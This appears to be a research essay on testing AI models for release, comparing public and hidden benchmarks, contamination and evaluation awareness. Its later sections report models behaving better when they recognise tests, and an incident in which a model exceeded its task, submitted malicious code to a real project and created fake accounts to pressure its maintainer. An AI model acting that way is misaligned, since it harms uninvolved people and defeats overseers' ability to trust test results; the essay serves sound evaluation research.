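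Summaries can also be too general to help with a particular release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from two years of testing. It covers more than 30 models, all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The public can use the pooled results to see how fast AI is improving, but not to judge whether a developer should have released a particular model.

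Vetted reviewers can examine a test in more depth. MLCommons reserves the full prompts, answers and scoring records for authorized auditors and researchers. So far, this access has included a review of the jailbreaks by one of its member organizations, which is better than no review but not fully independent. OpenAI had outsiders review its tests of how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, could become if someone trained it further for harm. Few outside organizations could have repeated such a large experiment. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. It also published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This shows that private review can correct a test, at least when the developer is willing to accept criticism.

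Using several testers makes it less likely that one tester's mistake will decide the outcome. Suppose each of two testers would miss a dangerous ability one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25, but if they use similar tests or rely on the same information from the developer, both may miss it almost one time in five. Anthropic described METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment, but METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge about earlier models. METR also said its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

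Governments could help by letting their testers share information with testers in other countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some kinds of information with partner institutes abroad, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. An institute that knew how another had tested a model could look for what the other had missed.

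For now, developers choose who tests their models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to the model before release, the first time it had left the institute out. Anthropic had not explained why when ITPro published the article. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company had paused some outside hacking tests after an earlier model submitted harmful code to a real software project during a UK AISI test. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. If a confidential test is to decide whether a model is released, the developer can't choose who runs it, so a release rule would have to name the testers and guarantee them enough time with the right version of the model.

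## The case for publishing the design and hiding the questions

Publishing a test's questions lets developers train a model to answer them, but keeping the whole test secret prevents outsiders from judging it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by publishing the test's design and keeping its questions hidden. Developers would then still know what ability or behavior the test measures.

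### What to publish and what to hide

Truong and colleagues want to hide the test content because large models train on much of the internet, including published tests. They count the method of combining many answers into one score as part of that content. They cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized the older ones. Most of the economic models they review also support some secrecy to discourage gaming.

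Supporters of this approach want to publish the design because a test's name can mislead. A test of "general intelligence" may mostly cover programming, and readers can notice this only if they know what the questions cover and how the tester validated them. A published design also makes it harder for a company that sells services to developers to make a test that favors its customers. When a test decides whether a model is released, a developer whose model failed could challenge the design without seeing any of the questions.

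### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests, none of which fully matches their proposal.

| Test | What outsiders can see | What the tester hides |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission exam | Specifications, the reasons for them, validation studies | Questions in current use |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, a US government agency | Protocols, error measures, detailed results | Test images, often even after the test |
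| SEAL, Scale AI's rankings of language models | Subject areas, general methods, results | Questions and scoring thresholds |
| Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes | Ranking formula, votes, past conversations | Nothing for long, but users keep writing new prompts |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of tests | Questions, answers, scoring code, results | Almost nothing, except some medical questions |

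Their proposal is modeled on the SAT. The exam's owner, the College Board, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups, so colleges can judge the exam without seeing the next set of questions. But AI testers have more trouble keeping questions secret. A student remembers a few questions, whereas a tester usually has to send every question in full to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Google DeepMind (2026) is trying to prevent this in a double-blind pilot with MLCommons and others.

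NIST can keep its test images private because companies submit their face recognition software to the agency. It tests all the software on the same images and reports how often each product mistakes one person for another or fails to match two images of the same person. It has also published an analysis of how errors vary with race, age and sex. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high, even though outsiders can see little of the specific tasks, because the agency has no commercial stake in the results.

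Scale AI's tests are harder to trust than NIST's because the company also produces training data for AI developers. Experts write the questions for SEAL, and Scale AI excludes models that may already have seen them. But if its staff write similar tasks for a client and for the test, the client's score could rise without anyone leaking a question. Outsiders can't check whether this happens. Since NIST and Scale AI both hide their questions, the difference in trust probably comes mostly from who runs the test.

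On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes with Elo, a public rating formula. Developers can't memorize prompts that nobody has written yet, but they can still choose which results to publish. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on the site and published only the strongest result. Truong and colleagues conclude that testers should hide the rule for combining answers as well as the questions. The Meta case doesn't support hiding the rule, because a developer could still pick the best of 27 results if the formula were secret. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent this.

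Unlike with SEAL, anyone can trace a HELM score back to individual answers, but anyone can also train on the questions. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did so deliberately with ten of HELM's tests. A tiny model trained on the MMLU questions scored almost 90% on them, while the best model on HELM's ranking had 81%. The tiny model scored below 3% on each of the nine tests it had not seen. The experiment shows that cheating is easy, but it doesn't measure how many developers do it.

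### AILuminate's practice and official tests

AILuminate, a test of chatbots' safeguards, is probably the most fully documented safety test that combines a public design with hidden questions. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The test covers 12 hazard categories, which are violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as medicine and law. For each category, MLCommons publishes rules on which answers are acceptable. For example, a chatbot may give medical advice if it adds a suitable disclaimer.

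Three contractors wrote most of the prompts. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test doesn't cover expert attackers or long conversations. According to MLCommons, the contractors produced more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, so that it could have a practice version and an official one. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons drew both versions at random from the same pool. Each has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category.

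Developers use the practice test to find and fix problems, and MLCommons uses the official one to set grades. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts. MLCommons provides the rest on request, though it calls the full set public.

A group of AI models grades the answers. MLCommons trained some of them on sample answers that three people had labeled acceptable or not by majority vote. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the grader could build it into the chatbot as a filter, block every answer the grader would reject, and get a perfect score even if the chatbot were not perfectly safe. MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly rejects many harmless ones.

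The rule for setting grades is public. MLCommons divides the chatbot's rate of unacceptable answers by a reference rate. To set the reference rate, it takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are fairly open for anyone to use, and picks the higher of their two rates. At least two such models will therefore always earn "Good" or better. The last column of the table uses an invented reference rate of 2%.

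| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | At most 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

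An "Excellent" grade allows only 12 unacceptable answers on 12,000 prompts. The other grades get harder to earn as the reference models improve, so a developer knows the formula in advance but not the exact rate of unacceptable answers its next model will be allowed. The grader's errors are large enough that a chatbot's true grade may be one step higher or lower, although they partly cancel out because they also affect the reference system.

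MLCommons wants the overall grade to help people make decisions, including whether to release a system. It doesn't set a pass mark for release, but a regulator could, for example by requiring a grade of at least "Good".

### The gap between the two halves

If a developer trains on the practice prompts, its chatbot should do better on them than on the official ones. Because MLCommons split AILuminate's prompts at random, a chatbot that wasn't trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on both sets. If 2% of its answers are unacceptable, the two rates would rarely differ by more than 0.4 percentage points by chance. Comparing them could therefore reveal even a small effect of training, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report how any system scored on the two sets.

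Scale AI has published such a comparison for a different test. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured how well 20 models use outside software, such as search engines and databases, to answer questions. They divided 1,000 tasks at random into a public half and a private half. Most models did better on the public half, and the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points.

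These gaps don't prove that anyone trained on the public tasks. With 500 tasks in each half, chance could give a model that passes 70% a gap of nearly six points. All the models were also tested on the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be slightly easier, most of the public scores would be higher. A gap of nearly ten points for one model is more suspicious than small gaps for many. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to look more closely, which seems right.

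### An exam that stays sealed until it is over

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose hiding the questions only until every model has taken the test. They take the idea from events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where competitors know the rules but see the problems only on the day of the contest.

The organizers first publish a syllabus that sets the format of questions and answers, the limits on time, length and tool use, the scoring policy, and what they will release afterward. They then ask outsiders to propose tasks. Under the simplest version of the rules, nobody who contributes a task may enter a model in the same round. A small committee selects and checks the tasks, puts them in an encrypted file and publishes the file's hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents. Even the types of task stay secret, so developers don't know whether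 their models will have to solve logic puzzles or extract facts from documents.

Developers must commit to one version of their model before testing begins, so they can't test 27 versions and publish the best score. The organizers run every model with the same software and settings. If they discover a scoring error, they must disclose it, fix it and test every model again. They publish the results, then release the tasks and scoring code within two to four weeks.

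The freeze is easier to enforce when a developer hands over the model itself, because the organizers then control what they run. If the model stays on the company's computers, the organizers have to trust that it doesn't change during the test, so Cruz and Aji would report these results separately.

Nobody has tried the proposal yet. Cruz and Aji suggest a first round of five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each. Their schedule runs 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing. Developers release models too often for a yearly exam to decide each release, so a regulator would need to prepare a stock of sealed exams and open a new one whenever a model was ready.

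### Secrecy for a time or for good

If the questions are secret only temporarily, outsiders can later check the ones behind a past result. If a faulty answer key kept a model off the market, its developer could prove that within weeks. Cruz and Aji criticize permanently private tests such as SEAL because researchers can't audit them or reuse the questions.

A sealed exam works only once, so organizers need new tasks for every round. The difficulty may change between rounds, which makes it hard to tell whether models have become safer or the exam has become easier. A tester who never releases the questions can give the same exam to next year's models, as long as nothing leaks.

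Questions that could help attackers are still dangerous long after the test. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication of such questions, removing the harmful details or coordinating the disclosure. Testers could therefore publish harmless questions once they retire them and show dangerous ones only to vetted reviewers. MLCommons could adopt this policy for AILuminate fairly easily, since it owns all the prompts, has reserved the right to publish them, and keeps spare ones to rotate into the official test.

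### What practice questions give away

Critics can object that 12,000 practice prompts reveal a great deal about 12,000 hidden ones by the same writers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's warning about training on imitations of published questions applies here. Such training would teach the model the style of the whole test, so its official score would rise along with its practice score and the gap between them would stay small.

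MLCommons relies partly on rules to prevent this. The license for the downloadable sample forbids training on it. Developers are also not allowed to tune a chatbot to selectively refuse the tested topics, and MLCommons can permanently ban those who break its rules. But it did not require developers to sign an agreement against training on the sample when it released the first version, and it checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations.

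A tester could instead make the practice questions less like the hidden ones, for example by using different writers. That would reveal less about the hidden questions, but a gap between the two scores would no longer be good evidence of cheating, because the hidden questions might be harder. They might also measure something else.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied that danger in a simulation. Six developers competed on 13 tests, each of which rewarded a different mix of six skills, and the researchers compared the test scores with how well the models served users. When all the tests became private, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on ten tests but grew on three, where the hidden questions gave more credit for skills in which the models were already strong. On a test of clinical reasoning, for instance, the hidden questions gave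 less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, so scores rose although the models had become no more useful to doctors.

This pattern disappeared when the hidden questions rewarded the same mix of skills as the public ones. The researchers chose the mixes and did not check whether real hidden tests drift this way. The result is still a good argument for a random split, as in AILuminate and MCP-Atlas, or at least for publishing evidence that the hidden questions match the design.

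### Who checks the hidden questions for errors

Outsiders find many of the errors in public tests. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. The faulty questions had hidden a large difference between the models, and researchers could fix those questions only because they could read them.

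Testers who hide their questions have to check them for flaws themselves or let selected outsiders do it. For MCP-Atlas, experts solved each task to make sure it had a solution, and other experts reviewed it. Another review checked for prompts that revealed which software to use. An AI model then checked the answer key, and people audited a random sample.

The checks on the first version of AILuminate were less thorough. Fifteen volunteers each judged whether 30 to 50 prompts were realistic. Together they covered at most 750 prompts across four languages, while the English test alone has 24,000. MLCommons (2026) acknowledges that people reviewed the first version only as needed. It now plans to record who wrote each prompt and why, track the share of prompts that qualified reviewers have checked, and send those reviewers the cases that are difficult for the automatic grader. It argues that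 it can publish these methods while keeping the prompts private.

Testers could also publish more data without revealing the questions. The statistical method that exposed bad questions in MMLU needs only a table of which models got which questions right. A tester could release that table with a number in place of each question. Outsiders could then point out that question 4,017 has an odd pattern of results, and a vetted reviewer could read the question to find out why.

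### Whether the pass mark can be public

Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds along with the questions. This fits poorly with their case for a public design, in which they call for openness about scoring criteria and how testers derive the scores. MLCommons has a better approach in its AILuminate benchmark. It publishes the rules for judging answers and the thresholds for each grade, and hides only the prompts and the grader. A developer who knows that "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% still doesn't know which prompts its chatbot has to handle.

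A public pass mark tells developers when they can stop. A company may lose interest in improving its safeguards once it expects to pass, or train a model to score just under the limit on a dangerous-capability test. Hiding the mark would make it harder to aim for, but it would also let the tester move the mark after seeing the scores, to favor or punish a company. A tester who wants a secret mark could at least put it in the sealed file before the test, as Cruz and Aji propose for the questions, and reveal it with the result. For most release tests, it would be simpler to publish the mark, set it with a safety margin and limit the number of attempts.

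## How much publication inflates test results

A developer who knows both the questions and the pass mark may be able to reach that mark without making the model safer. The questions may enter the training data by accident, or the developer may train the model on them or on close imitations, or tune the prompts and settings until the score improves. In experiments so far, the effect on scores has ranged from nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Almost all of these experiments used tests of mathematics, reasoning or programming, so they only partly show what would happen to a safety test.

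### Copies in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch to measure what happens when the training data contains copies of a published test. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems, and trained a separate model for each number of copies at each of five sizes. The largest models had 344 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

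Models that saw ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. But the models had only memorized the solutions, and their accuracy fell back to almost zero when the problems were reworded or the numbers were changed.

The memorization was also fragile. Testers can set how randomly a model chooses its words, and raising this setting from zero to a standard level cut heavily contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, and training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies of the test.

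A single stray copy may therefore do little harm, while a popular test that hundreds of websites repost could become useless. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers may be different for leading models. Even one copy made their models better at predicting the test's solutions word by word, although it didn't raise the models' scores, so a much larger model might need fewer than 100 copies.

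### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a public programming test that leading developers have all used. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts select 500 sound problems from an older test. Each problem comes from a real bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and automated checks test whether its solution works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test and advises other developers to stop too.

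One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the checks required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

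Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test. The best score had risen by six percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memorization could explain a rise of that size. OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the rise came from memorization, and earlier models may have memorized some of the same problems.

The other reason was errors in the test itself. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems. Most of the flaws were checks that rejected correct solutions or required things the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit of what the test could measure.

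OpenAI still recommended a public test, the public part of the newer SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also called for more tests that experts write privately.

### Training on imitations

Developers can remove exact copies of a test from their training data by searching for matching text, but imitations are much harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for imitations in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as an imitation if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found imitations of 76% of the problems in a test based on Codeforces contests, and of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the imitations.

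The researchers then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the unseen half. On a different test made up of detective puzzles, its accuracy stayed at about 28%. This suggests that the model had learned to do MuSR problems rather than to reason better, but the evidence is weak because 28% is barely better than guessing.

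Training on fewer imitations also raised scores. In another experiment, 10,000 training examples included four imitations of each problem in one half of MuSR, a rate based on what the researchers had found in Olmo 3's data. All three models trained this way scored 10 or 11 percentage points higher on the other, unseen half than the same models trained without the imitations.

Training on imitations of test problems doesn't always inflate scores. It barely raised scores on a test of logic puzzles. Training on imitations of MBPP problems raised accuracy by about 7 points on unseen MBPP problems and by almost 12 on a separate programming test, so the model had probably become better at programming.

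The MuSR result supports the warning that training on imitations of practice questions also raises the score on hidden questions from the same pool. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the gains disappeared as soon as the problems changed, probably because their models were too small to learn any mathematics. Spiesberger and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and could already solve many of the problems.

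### Accident or intent

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer deliberately trained on a test. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 31 open models for signs of training on MATH and on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. Both have separate problems for training and testing. They compared how well each model predicted the original text with how well it predicted paraphrases. A model that is much better at predicting the originals has probably seen them.

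About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the training problems. Developers may legitimately do this, and OpenAI disclosed doing so for GPT-4, but scores are hard to compare when other developers don't disclose it. Some test problems also appeared to have leaked. Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, correctly continued the text at every point the researchers checked in 25 of MATH's test problems.

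The method mainly compares the two sets. A model that trained on both may look like one that trained on neither, so the method can miss it. It also can't show what the developer intended. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report a suspicion that developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-bench, but concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

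### Tuned prompts and settings

A developer can also raise a score without further training by trying different prompts, settings or versions of the model and reporting the best result. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different tests.

Tuning a model for a test may be less common than the Llama case suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test of graduate-level science questions on leading models from 2023 to 2025, and most of its results closely matched the developers' own. The comparison covers only one test and one model per developer, so it can't rule out tuning on other tests or models.

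Testers can prevent most of this by running the test themselves on one fixed version of the model, whether or not the questions are public.

### Comparing a public test with a new one

Models may be trained on a public test, by accident or on purpose. To measure how much this inflates their scores, researchers can write a new test that closely resembles the public one and see how much worse the models do on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people.

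The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers checked whether they were. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models that the researchers believed had not trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

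Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation.

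This is reassuring about tests that have become easy for the best models, but less so about release tests, which should be hardest to pass for the models whose safety is in doubt.

Keeping a test private may not make it last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) analyzes 60 tests to find out what predicts saturation, the point at which the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors, and whether it was public or private made no reliable difference. But models can also saturate a test by getting better at the task, so this finding is only weak evidence about how much publication inflates scores.

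### A small change at a release gate

A few percentage points can decide whether a model passes a release gate, even though they may not matter much in a ranking. Suppose a gate uses 200 safeguard scenarios and allows at most 4 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 4% will fail 8 scenarios on average. If the failures are independent of each other, it will still pass about 10% of the time by luck.

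Now suppose the developer trains on the published scenarios, which halves the model's failure rate on them to 2% but leaves its failure rate in real use at 4%. The model will fail 4 scenarios on average and pass the test about 63% of the time.

A longer test doesn't solve this problem, because adding scenarios reduces the role of luck but not the inflation. With 2,000 scenarios and a limit of 40 failures, the original model would almost never pass, but after the same training it would pass slightly more than half the time.

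### When revision repairs the damage

If a model has improved only on the published scenarios, replacing them removes the advantage. The table shows the effect in the example with 200 scenarios.

| Share of scenarios replaced | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Half | 28% |
| Three-quarters | 17% |
| All | 10% |

Replacing half of the scenarios at each revision would still leave the model almost three times as likely to pass as it was before the training.

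The tester also has to run the new scenarios on the model before the developer can train on them. SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 problems for 18 months. LiveBench, a public test of general abilities, changes its questions monthly, but even that could be too slow. In the experiment with the smaller dose of imitations, each training run took five to eight hours on a single AI chip. Leading models need far more computing power, but their developers have it. No fixed schedule is fast enough, so the tester needs new scenarios for each model, kept secret until the developer has committed to a version, as in the exam that Cruz and Aji propose.

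Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a similar scheme in which the organizers would replace a fixed share of the questions with unpublished ones at each round of testing. They could release the retired questions for research but would never use them for scoring again. The questions that count would be secret until the test is over, so this is no longer strictly a published protocol, even if everything else about the test is public.

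Constantly revising a test is expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a fixed test becomes less precise as AI improves, and keeping it useful requires a steady supply of hard new questions from a small number of experts.

Revision also fails if the model has learned the style of the test, as probably happened with MuSR. Testers can ask different people to write some of the new scenarios from the published design. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend running a related test alongside the main one. A model that improves only on the main test has probably learned that test.

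### What carries over to safeguard tests

Inflated scores are worse in a safeguard test than in a dangerous-capability test. They make a model look safer than it is in the first, but would probably cause an unnecessary delay or safeguard in the second. But accidental contamination is probably less of a problem for safeguard tests. The copies of MATH in the training data included solutions, which the models could memorize. A published list of harmful requests usually doesn't include refusals, and a model won't learn to refuse a request just by reading it.

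Deliberate training is probably easier for refusal tests, because a single sentence of refusal can work for every harmful request, whereas memorized solutions broke down as they got longer. Small changes also matter more. A loss of 8% on school arithmetic leaves a model's reputation mostly intact, but in the release-gate example a change of two percentage points was enough to let a bad model through more often than not. However, training a model to refuse the published requests may also teach it to refuse similar ones that aren't on the test, as supporters of published tests hope. The imitations of MBPP improved programming more generally in much the same way.

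Nobody appears to have published a comparison in 2026 of public and hidden versions of the same safety test. The closest evidence is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which found that ten filters that screen requests to chatbots were 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones. The new prompts may simply have been harder, so the gaps don't show how much publication inflated the public scores.

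### The missing measurement

A better experiment would start with a large pool of new safeguard scenarios, which the tester divides at random into a set to publish and a set to hide. A second team, which has not seen the pool, writes a third set from the same design. Before publishing anything, the tester runs all three sets on existing models to measure each set's difficulty. It then publishes the first set and runs all three again on every model the same developers release over the next year or two.

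Each set would need about 1,100 scenarios to give the tester an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%. With 200 scenarios per set, the tester would usually miss that difference. AILuminate's practice and official sets are easily large enough, and Ghosh and colleagues mention reserve prompts for detecting this kind of problem. MLCommons would mainly have to add the independently written set, publish the practice prompts in full, and report the scores separately.

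Hidden test sets must stay hidden through many rounds of testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google's pilot aims to keep them hidden when testing one of its smaller Gemini models. The test runs in a secure computing environment where the developer can't see the prompts and the tester can't see the model's weights.

If failures then fall much more on the published set than on the hidden and independently written sets, developers are fixing the published scenarios and little else, and a release gate should use questions they have not seen. If failures fall on the published and hidden sets but not on the independently written one, the models have learned the style of the test, and hiding more questions from the same pool won't help. A similar fall on all three sets would mean that publication had not inflated the scores.

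## Whether models recognise tests, published or secret

A release test can mislead even if no question has leaked, because the model may work out that it is being tested. *Test recognition*, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass and then behave worse with real users.

Recognising tests could improve a model's results more than training on the questions does. In the earlier example of a gate with 200 safeguard scenarios, a model with a true failure rate of 4% had about a 10% chance of passing. If the model recognises three-quarters of the scenarios as tests and never fails on those, its failure rate on the test drops to 1%, and its chance of passing rises to about 95%. New scenarios don't help if the model recognises them just as easily.

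### How researchers measure recognition

Researchers can show a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this kind, which used 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

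Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

This method shows what a model can recognise when asked, but the same model may never consider the question while working, and it may answer dishonestly. The scores depend on the wording of the questions and on which model took part in the real conversations. Every model Li and colleagues tested rated conversations with Claude models as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models. The researchers warn that such biases can be larger than the differences between the models.

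Testers can instead read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo cautioned that the lower figure is not clearly an improvement, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. OpenAI notes that models may also switch between stated beliefs about their situation, so a single yes or no for a whole run can be misleading.

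Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of recognition that don't appear in its text. When Anthropic audits its own models automatically, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the signs of recognition appear connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

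These figures come from the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), in which cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether recognising a test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The method also depends on how the investigator and the judge interpret the signals, and most outside testers lack the access it requires.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

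Recognising a test would be harmless if models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected one. Anthropic asks for this in its guidance for Claude. The model may say that it suspects a test, but it should still act as if the consequences may be real.

Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's recognition of tests and decreased when they added it. Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in their compliance with requests, and another in which models' stated recognition of tests had a limited effect on their behaviour.

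Newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some prompts began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as "very tentative", and this comparison covers only one task.

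*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in similar situations in real use. A release decision based on such tests would be more likely to block a safe model than to approve a dangerous one.

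Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective or a wrong one moved scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore affect its score more than whether it recognizes the test. This could also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence revealed that the benchmark was about behavior.

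### The replay of the July incident

In the July 2026 UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. It had incorrectly described the people it was targeting as simulated.

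*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI replayed that run without internet access. The researchers stopped just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

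The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably favored conclusions that let it finish the task. A model that mistakes real life for a test could do more damage than one that correctly recognizes a test.

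The institute also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
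| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
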